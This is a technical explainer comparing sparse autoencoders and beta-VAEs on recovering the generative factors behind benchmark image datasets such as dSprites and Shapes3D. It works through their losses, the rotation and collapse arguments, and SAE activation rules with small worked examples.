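# Sparse autoencoders and variational autoencoders compared on recovering the factors behind images

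## The question and the image datasets used to test it

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers, and its decoder tries to rebuild the input from that list. Each position in the list is called a latent. The designer doesn't specify what each latent should represent, so any meaning it acquires comes from the data, the architecture and any extra constraints the designer adds to the training.

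Variational autoencoders and sparse autoencoders both constrain their latents during training. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) describes a variational autoencoder (VAE) as a stochastic autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over the latents. Training keeps that distribution close to a fixed prior distribution. Beta-VAE multiplies the penalty for departing from the prior by a number, beta, usually above 1. Its designers wanted it to separate the causes of variation in images. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has more latents than its input has dimensions, and its training allows only a few of them to be active on any one input. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what neural networks compute internally, mostly train SAEs on the activations inside another network.

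The question is whether SAEs recover the factors behind a set of images as well as beta-VAE and related models do. No large study appears to have scored current SAEs and beta-VAE on the same images with the same metrics, so any answer has to combine experiments that each tested part of the question.

### What it means to recover a factor

A generative factor is one of the variables used to produce the data. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (Julka, Wang and Granitzer, 2024) describes the process as a function g that takes a list of factor values z and returns an image x = g(z). The autoencoder receives only x and computes a code c. If g is a graphics program, z is known for every image, so a researcher can compare c with z and look for matches.

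A latent recovers a factor, roughly, when it changes with that factor and stays the same when the others change. Researchers call a code with this property disentangled. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) describe the intuition as a change in one factor leading to a change in one latent, and add that no formal definition is widely accepted. Part of the reason is that the intuition combines two properties, which Julka and colleagues distinguish as modularity, where each latent responds to a single factor, and compactness, where a single latent carries each factor. If two latents both track an object's horizontal position and ignore everything else, the code is modular but not compact, and researchers disagree about whether that is a fault. They agree that it is a fault for one latent to mix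 position with size.

It is easy to confuse recovering a factor with merely keeping the information about it. Take an object at horizontal position x and vertical position y, and a code with the two latents

a = (x + y)/√2 and b = (x − y)/√2.

The latents a and b keep all the information about the object's position, since x = (a + b)/√2 and y = (a − b)/√2. But the code is a rotated version of the one a researcher would want. Moving the object to the right changes both latents, and neither represents horizontal position by itself.

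*DSReg* (2026) gives a practical reason to think that rotating the latents matters even when no information is lost. Its experiments mixed the true variables of simulated environments with a random rotation, then compared a method for recovering individual latents with one that leaves them mixed. They used six probes in which a later component could draw on only a few latents, such as editing one aspect of an image or fitting a controller from a small number of examples. The unmixed latents did better on all six, while the two methods performed similarly on checks of the code as a whole. The advantage therefore came from how the code arranged its information. A person inspecting latents one at a time has much the same limitation as a component that can use only a few.

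### The datasets

The standard test images come from short lists of factors that the makers chose in advance. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released *dSprites* as a "unit test" of disentanglement. Each image is 64 pixels on a side and shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. The shape varies in scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The documentation also lists colour as a factor, but white is its only value, so most authors count five factors. It also calls the factors "latents", which can confuse readers who know the term from work on autoencoders. Burgess and Kim's *3D Shapes Dataset* (2018), usually called Shapes3D, does the same for a simple three-dimensional scene in colour, in which an object stands on a floor in front of a wall.

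| Dataset | Factors, with the number of values each takes | Images |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape 3, scale 6, orientation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 |
| Shapes3D | floor hue 10, wall hue 10, object hue 10, scale 8, shape 4, orientation 15 | 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000 |
| MPI3D | object colour 6, object shape 6, object size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, two arm joints 40 each | 6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 1,036,800 in each version |

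Each dataset contains every combination of factor values exactly once, so the number of images equals the product of the number of values for each factor. An image drawn at random from dSprites has a 1/737,280 chance of showing any particular combination. That equals 1/3 × 1/6 × 1/40 × 1/32 × 1/32, the product of the chances of the separate values, which is what it means for the factors to be statistically independent. For example, knowing that the shape is a heart doesn't help predict its horizontal position, because 7,680 of the 245,760 hearts, or one in 32, lie at each position, and the same is true of squares and ellipses. If someone deleted all the hearts at the smallest scale, the number of images would fall below the product, and knowing the shape would help predict the scale.

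Independent factors make the results much easier to interpret. When two factors tend to occur together, as they do in most photographs, a latent that tracks one will partly track the other, and a researcher cannot easily tell whether the model or the data is responsible. A complete grid removes this ambiguity and also allows controlled comparisons. For any dSprites image, the dataset holds 108 others that differ from it in exactly one factor (2 in shape, 5 in scale, 39 in orientation and 31 in each position coordinate), so a researcher can change a single factor and see which latents change.

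The test favours VAEs, because the usual VAE prior treats the latents as independent of one another, and the factors in these datasets are independent too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *SynthSAEBench* that features inside a neural network rarely are, because concepts that occur together in the data tend to become active together.

The factors also differ in type. Tonnaer classes shape as categorical in both datasets, orientation in dSprites as cyclic, and the hues in Shapes3D as cyclic too, because the colour wheel is a loop. An image does not always determine its factors. For example, a dSprites square looks much the same after a quarter turn, so no encoder can be expected to recover its full orientation from the pixels.

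Two other datasets appear often. Cars3D is smaller, with 17,568 renderings of computer models of cars. It has three factors, including the viewing angle around the car, which varies in 24 steps of 15 degrees. MPI3D is the most realistic of the four datasets. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) describes how its makers mounted 3D-printed objects on a robotic arm inside a closed, evenly lit box and photographed every combination of seven factors. They also rendered every combination twice, once realistically and once crudely. To avoid the problem of the turned square, they made sure that the arm never turns an object about one of its axes of rotational symmetry, so the arm's joint angles stay visible in the image.

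The grid's three versions made it possible to test whether conclusions from rendered images hold for photographs. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* reports results for 270 models trained with beta-VAE and five related methods. Models trained on renderings scored poorly on the photographs. The choice of method and settings carried over better. The combination that did best on the crude renderings, when retrained on photographs, beat a random choice 78% of the time. The figure was 72% for the realistic renderings, and chance would give 50%. Rendered images therefore seem fairly reliable for choosing a method, but not for predicting how a particular trained model will behave on other kinds of images.

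Researchers still use all four datasets. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) calls Cars3D, Shapes3D and MPI3D standard benchmarks, and *From Core to Detail* (2026) compares its models on dSprites and Shapes3D.

### Few factors or many features

These datasets come from disentanglement research, which assumes that a few variables explain a large, complicated observation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trace the goal of disentanglement to a position paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who wanted representations that "separate the various explanatory sources" of the data. Locatello and colleagues accordingly gave every model 10 latents, more than enough for the five factors of dSprites or the six of Shapes3D, and *From Core to Detail* still scores 10 latents per model. In this tradition, the surplus latents should ideally go unused. *ARD-VAE* (2025)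 treats the number of known factors as the correct number of latents for a model to use.

Dictionary learning, the tradition behind SAEs, addresses the opposite problem of having too many things to represent in too little space. It rebuilds each input by adding up directions, in varying amounts, from a set called the dictionary. Interpretability researchers turned to it because single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

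The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is loosely a meaningful property that the network represents as a direction in its activations. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks trained to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. When most features were present in most inputs, the network kept only the most important ones, one per dimension, but when each feature was rare, it stored extra features in overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, but rare features seldom occur together, so the interference seldom does much harm.

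In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's best-known SAE paper, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the activations of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In their related-work section, they count dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, as part of the broader disentanglement literature, because both look for a set of axes that isolates the factors of variation. But dictionary learning and the superposition hypothesis assume more features than dimensions, whereas disentanglement research generally assumes as many features as dimensions, or fewer. Templeton and colleagues therefore place dictionary learning closer to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a smaller number of measurements. Their largest SAE had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token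 (a word or piece of a word).

Bricken and colleagues stress that asking for more features than dimensions changes the problem itself. Even someone who knew every feature's direction would have to infer many feature values from fewer activation values, and in general such a problem has infinitely many solutions. Sparsity narrows them down, because few of them use only a handful of features. This difficulty doesn't arise with 10 latents and five factors. The obstacle there is the rotation described earlier, because many sets of axes hold the same information and the method has to find the right one. Elhage and colleagues draw a similar contrast. Disentanglement research tries to make particular axes special in a representation that has no preferred axes by default, whereas many layers of neurons already have preferred axes and the problem is that too many features share them.

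Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition could be one reason disentanglement has proved difficult, if real data depend on many rare features that matter only in aggregate. This is a conjecture, and they had not examined VAEs. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* adds a sparsity penalty to existing disentanglement methods, including VAEs, and reports that it helps in most of the combinations tested. Unlike an SAE, which limits how many latents are active, this penalty limits how many connections link latents to outputs.

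Rendered images suit beta-VAE better than SAEs. SAEs are meant for representations that have more features than dimensions. A dSprites image has 4,096 pixels and only five factors, so the data doesn't have this problem, though it could still arise inside a network that processes the images. An SAE that did badly on dSprites might therefore still do well where thousands of rare features have to fit into fewer dimensions.

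### Why interpretability researchers want known factors

Despite that mismatch, images of hearts and coloured floors are useful to people who study language models, because language models have no known set of features to check an SAE against. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this ignorance of a model's "true features" a central obstacle to improving SAEs, since researchers cannot tell which features an SAE missed or merged when it scores badly on a task. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge the same gap. They could measure precisely how well their SAEs met the training objective, a mix of accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but the objective was a proxy for interpretability, and they had no principled way to tell whether they had struck the right balance between its two parts.

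Vision models have nearly the same problem, even though people can look at the pictures. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can infer whether an SAE's latents match human concepts from its design or from how well it reconstructs its input. Researchers have to test for the match, and a convincing test changes one attribute of an image and nothing else. Ordinary photographs almost never come in pairs that differ in only one attribute, so Klotz and colleagues had to create them, for instance by producing two pictures of a bird that differ only in whether the belly is plain or striped. dSprites and Shapes3D already include such pairs for every image.

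Another way to get an answer key is to skip images and plant the features directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space, add some of them together to make artificial activations, and then check how many of the directions an SAE finds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this benchmark because an SAE's true quality can be computed only on a synthetic model. Planted features suit SAEs, as independent factors suit VAEs, because the data are sparse sums of fixed directions, which is what an SAE assumes. Images from a graphics program need not fit that assumption. Moving a heart across the screen changes which pixels are white, and no single direction in pixel space corresponds to "further right".

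## How variational autoencoders separate factors

A VAE never receives the factor values, so something in its training must cause a latent to track an object's hue or position. Researchers at first attributed this to the pressure towards independent latents. Later researchers have given at least as much weight to the shape of the noise the encoder adds.

### From image to code and back

For each image, the encoder outputs two numbers per latent, a mean μ_j and a variance σ_j². The model draws a value for the latent from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the drawn values. A random draw would ordinarily get in the way of training, which depends on knowing how a small change in the encoder alters the result. VAEs therefore draw noise ε_j from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and compute

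z_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j,

so that the drawn value changes smoothly with the encoder's outputs. Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021), in *β-VAE Reproducibility*, call this step crucial, because it gives a much steadier training signal than general-purpose alternatives.

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = reconstruction error + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the distribution that the encoder outputs for image x, and p(z) is the prior, usually a standard normal distribution for each latent, independent of the others. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it equals zero only when they are identical. For normal distributions it has a simple form, which Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, give as

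KL = ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1).

A latent with mean 0 and variance 1 for every image adds nothing to the penalty, but its value is pure noise. To carry information, a latent needs a mean that varies from image to image and a variance small enough to keep those means distinguishable. Both raise the penalty. For example, a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01 add ½(1 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1) = 2.31 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

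Beta-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced, changes one thing:

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

*High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) explains β in terms of data compression. The KL term is the rate, or the amount of information used to encode an image, and the reconstruction error is the distortion. β sets the weight of the rate relative to the distortion, so different values of β give different trade-offs between a short code and an accurate reconstruction.

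### What the penalty contains

Why a higher price should separate factors is not obvious from the formula. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, answered by splitting the KL term into parts. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, which one samples by picking an image at random and encoding it. The KL term, averaged over images, then equals

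I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ_j KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j)).

I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much information a code carries about its image. TC(z) is the total correlation, the KL divergence between q(z) and the distribution the latents would have if each kept its own distribution but was independent of the others. It is zero for independent latents and 0.51 nats for two normally distributed latents with a correlation of 0.8. The final sum compares each latent's own distribution with the prior.

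Chen and colleagues argue that beta-VAE works because it penalises total correlation. The penalty on mutual information comes along with it and does harm. As Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, put the problem, a code that holds too little information about the image cannot reveal the factors, however independent its latents are. Both groups therefore kept the ordinary VAE loss and put extra weight on total correlation alone:

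beta-TCVAE: reconstruction error + I(x; z) + β × TC(z) + Σ_j KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j))

FactorVAE: reconstruction error + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + γ × TC(z)

The two losses are the same when β = 1 + γ. The methods differ in how they estimate total correlation, which is hard to compute because q(z) depends on every image in the dataset. Beta-TCVAE estimates it from each training batch with a weighted formula, which introduces some bias. FactorVAE trains a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish real codes from scrambled ones. It scrambles a batch of codes by shuffling each latent's values separately across the batch, which preserves each latent's distribution but breaks any dependence between latents. If the discriminator assigns probability D to a code being real, the average of log(D/(1 − D)) over real codes approximates the total correlation. When the latents are independent, real and scrambled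 codes have the same distribution, so D is ½ and the estimate is zero.

Chen and colleagues tried dropping the mutual information penalty and found no significant difference, so they concluded that the weight on total correlation was the one worth tuning. Kim and Mnih caution that an encoder that outputs the prior for every image has zero total correlation but a useless code. Low total correlation is therefore informative only if the code still supports good reconstructions.

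Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan proposed a related method, DIP-VAE, in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017). It adds a penalty on the distance between q(z) and the prior, but in practice it controls only covariances. *Disentanglement Challenge* (2019) gives the two versions, both of which push the covariance between any two latents towards 0 and the variance of each towards 1. DIP-VAE-I applies this to the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II to the sampled latents. The computation is simple, but zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence.

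### Why latents line up with factors

Total correlation cannot fully explain beta-VAE's success, because the other parts of the penalty can cancel it. An object's position (x, y) and the rotated code (a, b), which mixes the two coordinates equally, again provide an example. In dSprites, x and y are both uniformly distributed. If the encoder copies x and y into two latents, rescaled to variance 1, with very little noise, the latents are independent, so their total correlation is zero. The per-latent terms add up to 0.353 nats because the latents are distributed uniformly rather than normally.

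Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes the new latents, a and b, depend on each other, because b has to be near its midpoint whenever a is at an extreme. The total correlation rises to 0.307 nats. But a and b have triangular distributions, which are closer to a bell curve, so the per-latent terms together fall to 0.046. The sum is still 0.353, and the mutual information and reconstruction error are unchanged. Beta-VAE multiplies the whole sum by β, so it scores the two codes equally at every value of β. FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE favour the unrotated code because they give extra weight to the total correlation. DIP-VAE does not, because a and b have zero covariance despite being dependent. Even FactorVAE cannot detect the rotation if the encoder first transforms each position to follow a bell curve, a construction related to the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues.

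Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) prove in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* that rotating every code leaves the beta-VAE loss exactly the same if the decoder starts by undoing the rotation. The proof requires the prior to be an isotropic normal distribution, which has the same variance in every direction, and the encoder to be free to output any covariance matrix. On this argument, the beta-VAE loss does not favor the true factors over an arbitrary mixture of them.

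Ordinary VAEs meet the condition on the prior but not the one on the encoder. Their encoders output a variance for each latent but no covariances, so the covariance matrix is diagonal. If two latents have noise variances of 0.01 and 0.25, rotating them by 45 degrees gives each a variance of 0.13 and the pair a covariance of −0.12, which a diagonal encoder cannot represent. Mathieu and colleagues acknowledge this exception and note that a diagonal encoder may let β influence disentanglement indirectly.

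Rolínek and colleagues worked out how. When a latent's variance is far below 1, the KL formula depends on it almost entirely through −½ log σ_j². Holding the penalty constant therefore fixes the product of the variances, and training has to divide a limited budget of precision among the latents. They illustrate this with a decoder that turns two latents, u and v, into three outputs:

4u + v, −3u + v, 5u − v.

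Noise in the latents adds an expected squared error of 50σ_u² + 3σ_v², where 50 = 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 = 1² + 1² + 1². If σ_u σ_v = 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3) = 24.5, which training reaches by making u much more precise than v. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the squared effects are 30.5 and 22.5. They still add up to 53, but the smallest error rises to 2√(30.5 × 22.5) = 52.4 because both latents now matter about equally, and neither can be imprecise without adding substantial error. An encoder with unrestricted covariance could rotate its noise along with the code, so its error would not increase.

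The noise generally causes the least error when the latents change the image in orthogonal directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), the classical method for finding the directions in which data vary most, picks directions in the same way. Rolínek and colleagues call the effect an accident because designers had made encoders diagonal for computational convenience. But principal directions need not be the true factors. In the example, the effects of u and v are not quite orthogonal, and rotating the axes by about 5 degrees lowers the error further, from 24.5 to 23.2. If u and v were the factors that generated the data, training would move the latents slightly away from them.

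The argument also works only if the latents differ in how strongly they affect the image. Moving a round object to the right changes the pixels about as much as moving it up, so the two position latents should have similar noise, and a diagonal encoder can represent the rotated coordinates (a, b) as well as it represents (x, y). The objective of an ordinary beta-VAE can therefore still score the two pairs equally.

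Several experiments have removed the diagonal restriction. Rolínek and colleagues trained beta-VAEs on dSprites with diagonal and with full covariance matrices, and scored how exclusively each factor belonged to one latent, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.33 with diagonal covariance and 0.12 with full covariance, only slightly above the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replaced the diagonal encoder distribution with a more flexible one built from a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations. Over 10 training runs, a measure of whether each latent tracks only one factor fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D, though beta-VAE's results on Shapes3D varied widely between runs. If independence were all that mattered, the scores should have risen, because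 the flexible distribution can match the prior better.

A flow changes more about an encoder than its alignment, but the simpler change to a full covariance matrix had a similar effect. Simon and colleagues also point out that normalizing flows used on their own as generative models have the same total correlation term in their loss, yet do not usually disentangle. Together, these results are strong evidence against Chen and colleagues' view that total correlation is the reason for beta-VAE's success. Extra weight on total correlation may still help once the encoder is diagonal.

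The mechanism is also unreliable, for reasons that an equation in Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, makes clear. For a decoder with normally distributed noise of variance s², the best encoder covariance Σ for an image satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/(βs²)) × average of (JᵀJ − C).

J is the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each latent changes each pixel, and C is a term that depends on the decoder's curvature. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are zero when the latents change the image in orthogonal directions. For Σ to be diagonal, the off-diagonal entries on the right side of the equation must average to zero, after subtracting C, over the codes the encoder is likely to draw for that image. Non-zero entries can cancel in this average, so the latents' effects need not be orthogonal at every point. Allen suggests that this explains why separate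 runs of the same VAE disentangle to different degrees. A larger β widens each image's distribution of codes, so the condition applies over a larger region. In Allen's dSprites experiments, disentanglement broadly rose with β for diagonal encoders but showed no clear trend for encoders with full covariance.

### Changing the prior

Mathieu and colleagues instead took their theorem as a reason to use a prior that isn't round, since a round one permits rotations. On dSprites they tried normal priors with a different variance for each latent, and Student-t priors, which have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Both improved disentanglement at a given reconstruction quality, whereas raising β with the standard prior did not. These results are averages over 100 trained networks per setting, and individual networks varied greatly.

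They also built a sparse prior, which brings a VAE closer to the idea behind SAEs. Each latent follows a mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero, a wide one with variance 1 for "on" and a narrow one with variance 0.05 for "off":

p(z_j) = (1 − γ) N(0, 1) + γ N(0, 0.05).

Here γ is the share of "off" values, not the weight in FactorVAE. With γ = 0.8, a latent should be close to zero for most images. Mathieu and colleagues trained the model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and found that changing the prior made the codes much sparser only when they added a separate penalty on the distance between q(z) and the prior. Trousers, dresses and shirts then mostly used different latents, and changing one of these latents altered the gap between the trouser legs.

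Because Fashion-MNIST has no known generative factors, the experiment tested only whether a VAE can learn sparse codes, not whether sparsity helps it recover factors. A standard VAE instead reduces its penalty by switching off the same latents for all images.

### How raising beta destroys information

A small example shows which latents a VAE stops using first. The images show a simple scene in which only the brightness of the floor and the brightness of an object vary, independently and with normal distributions. The floor covers four times as many pixels as the object, so it contributes four times as much variance to the image, say 16 versus 4. Each factor changes its own pixels, so their effects are orthogonal. The VAE is linear and has two latents, and its decoder assumes a fixed noise variance of 1.

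Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, prove that a linear VAE with a diagonal encoder recovers the principal components exactly if their variances differ. Here, one latent tracks the floor and the other tracks the object. The paper also shows that raising β has the same effect on training as assuming noisier images, so a latent stays in use only while its component's variance exceeds β times the noise variance. While in use, it carries ½ log₂(component variance/β) bits.

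| β | Bits about the floor | Bits about the object | Squared error, floor | Squared error, object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 4 |

The object's latent switches off at β = 4 and the floor's at β = 16. The order depends on how much each factor changes the pixels, not on how much it matters to a person looking at the scene. Something similar happens in deep networks. Kim and Mnih show a beta-VAE trained on dSprites that used three latents to encode horizontal position, vertical position and scale, and did not encode orientation.

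Posterior collapse occurs when the encoder outputs the prior regardless of the image. Ichikawa and Hukushima analysed linear VAEs with fixed decoder noise, in the limit where the numbers of images and pixels both grow large. They found that a larger dataset helps prevent collapse when β is below a critical value, though the amount of data needed grows as β approaches that value. Above that value, collapse is inevitable for any amount of data.

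Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, prove that in linear models that also learn the decoder's noise level, any β above 1 eventually drives the mutual information between latents and factors to zero. In the example of the floor and the object, with β = 2 and a noise variance of 1, both latents stay in use, but each leaves a squared error of 2. A decoder that learns its noise level raises its estimate to 2, which puts the threshold for staying in use at 2 × 2 = 4 and switches off the object's latent. The floor's error then grows to 4 and then to 8. Once the noise estimate reaches 8, the threshold is 16 and the floor's latent switches off too. At β = 1 the error equals the assumed noise, so the noise estimate does not rise.

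Vu and colleagues confirmed the result in simulations with 100 observed variables, 10 latents and 5 factors, repeating each setting 50 times from random starting points. The latents abruptly stopped matching the factors once β exceeded 1. They then trained convolutional VAEs with 15 latents on dSprites, Shapes3D and the photographic version of MPI3D, using eight values of β from 1 to 256 and 10 runs for each. Disentanglement peaked at intermediate values and declined gradually at large ones, most clearly on the photographs, with no distinct change at β = 1. These networks used a Bernoulli decoder, which has no separate noise level to learn, so the cycle in the linear proof could not work the same way. The experiments support the broader claim that a large β erases information about the factors, but they don't support a threshold of 1 for networks used in practice.

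As a remedy, Vu and colleagues add a second reconstruction penalty, λ times the squared error. They trained beta-VAEs for 150,000 steps, then for another 50,000 with the new term, which improved reconstructions and reduced the drop in disentanglement at large β. In the linear example with fixed noise, though, adding this term is equivalent to lowering β. At β = 8 and λ = 4, the loss is 4.5 times the squared error plus 8 times the KL term, so the best code is the same as for an ordinary beta-VAE with β = 8/9. The equivalence is only approximate for a Bernoulli decoder, but part of the benefit probably comes from weakening a KL penalty that was too strong.

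Allen tested another way to avoid the trade-off between reconstruction and disentanglement on dSprites, starting with β = 1 and reducing it to 0.001 during training. The model had both sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement, which suggests that a strong penalty matters mainly while the model is still learning what each latent represents.

No single value of β suits every dataset, because the penalty that β scales is weighed against a reconstruction error whose size depends on the images. Fil and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 10. On dSprites, values above 1 did better than the ordinary VAE's value of 1, but on MPI3D's crude renderings the best value was 0.1.

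## How sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) limits how many latents it can use at once to encode an image, whereas a beta-VAE limits how precisely its latents can encode it. An SAE adds no noise and has no prior, and its linear decoder only computes a weighted sum.

The method goes back to research on vision. Simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to patterns, such as edges, that occupy a small area and have a particular orientation and scale. Some earlier models of these cells relied on PCA, but Olshausen and Field (1996) showed that the principal components of 8-by-8-pixel patches of natural scenes look quite different from the patterns these cells respond to. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, published the same year, they learned a dictionary of pixel patterns that could describe each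 patch with only a few of its entries, and these entries resembled the cells' patterns. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied dictionaries with more patterns than input dimensions, which most SAEs also use today. Later researchers added an encoder, which computes the code in one step and so replaces a separate search for each input.

### The encoder, the decoder and the penalty

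Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic SAE for an input x as

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The encoder subtracts a fixed vector b_pre from the input, computes one weighted sum per latent and adds a bias. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own column of W_dec, adds up the scaled columns and adds b_pre back. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latents' values.

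For example, three latents can share a two-dimensional space if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose the encoder has zero biases and measures how far the input extends along each direction. For the input 2d₁ = (2, 0), the measurements are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the decoder returns (2, 0) exactly. But for d₁ + d₂ the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the decoder returns a vector half as long as the input. The encoder works well with one feature present but badly with two, which is why SAEs depend on features being sparse.

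Halving every latent and doubling every decoder column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each column at 1.

Low loss doesn't guarantee that the columns are the right directions. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture, tested this on artificial activations. They chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about five of them. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. After training, they found the most similar column for each original direction and averaged the similarities.

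The SAE recovered almost all the planted directions, which slightly surprised the researchers. It did so over nearly a tenfold range of λ and with dictionaries one to eight times as large as the planted set. When λ was too low, the SAE still reconstructed its inputs well but recovered the directions poorly. The researchers acknowledge that the score ignores surplus dictionary entries, so redundant copies of a feature don't lower it.

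The results on a small language model were much less clear. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions. Sharkey later called these results "underwhelming" and suspected that the SAEs needed more training. Nevertheless, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and a team that Sharkey supervised both used much the same method on language models in 2023.

### Choosing which latents stay active

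The L1 penalty favors small latent values as well as few active latents. A reader of the interim report gave the example of one latent that has to reproduce the number 2. If the loss is (2 − z)² + z, the best value of z is 1.5. With a penalty of λz, the best value falls short by λ/2, an effect called shrinkage. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in trained SAEs by adjusting the values of the active latents to improve the reconstruction, while keeping the dictionary and the set of active latents fixed. In SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the values rose on average, which is consistent with the penalty having made them too small.

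*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem with ReLU. When a feature is absent, the encoder's output for it is usually low but not always negative, so some latents become active by mistake. Lowering the bias removes these errors but also reduces the values of latents that should be active.

Newer SAEs separate the choice of active latents from their values. The table compares four rules on the same invented encoder outputs, which are 3, 2.5, 2 and 0.4 for a complicated input, and 1.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −1 for a simple one.

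| Rule | Latents for the complicated input | Latents for the simple input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with biases lowered by 0.5 | 2.5, 2, 1.5, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, with k = 2 | 3, 2.5, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, with an average of 2 | 3, 2.5, 2, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds of 0.5 | 3, 2.5, 2, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted from earlier work by Makhzani and Frey, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty, so it avoids shrinkage, and the researcher can choose L0 directly. But it keeps the same number of latents for every input, so in the table it drops a strong latent from the complicated input and keeps a weak one for the simple input.

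In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs. In their experiments, some inputs then used only one latent and others used more than 80. After training, they replace the selection across the batch with a fixed threshold, so an input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch.

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. It leaves values above the threshold unchanged, and its penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their values. A tiny change in a threshold usually alters neither the count nor the reconstruction, so ordinary training has no gradient for adjusting the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore treat the jump as a narrow ramp when they compute the gradient. Unlike the two TopK methods, JumpReLU needs some trial and error with λ to reach a chosen L0.

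These methods mainly improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. On activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK. BatchTopK beat both on GPT-2 Small, but its results against JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B were mixed. These comparisons don't measure whether latents match known factors. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people and language models assess individual latents, and those from JumpReLU and TopK seemed about equally interpretable.

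### Why it matters whether the input is pixels or activations

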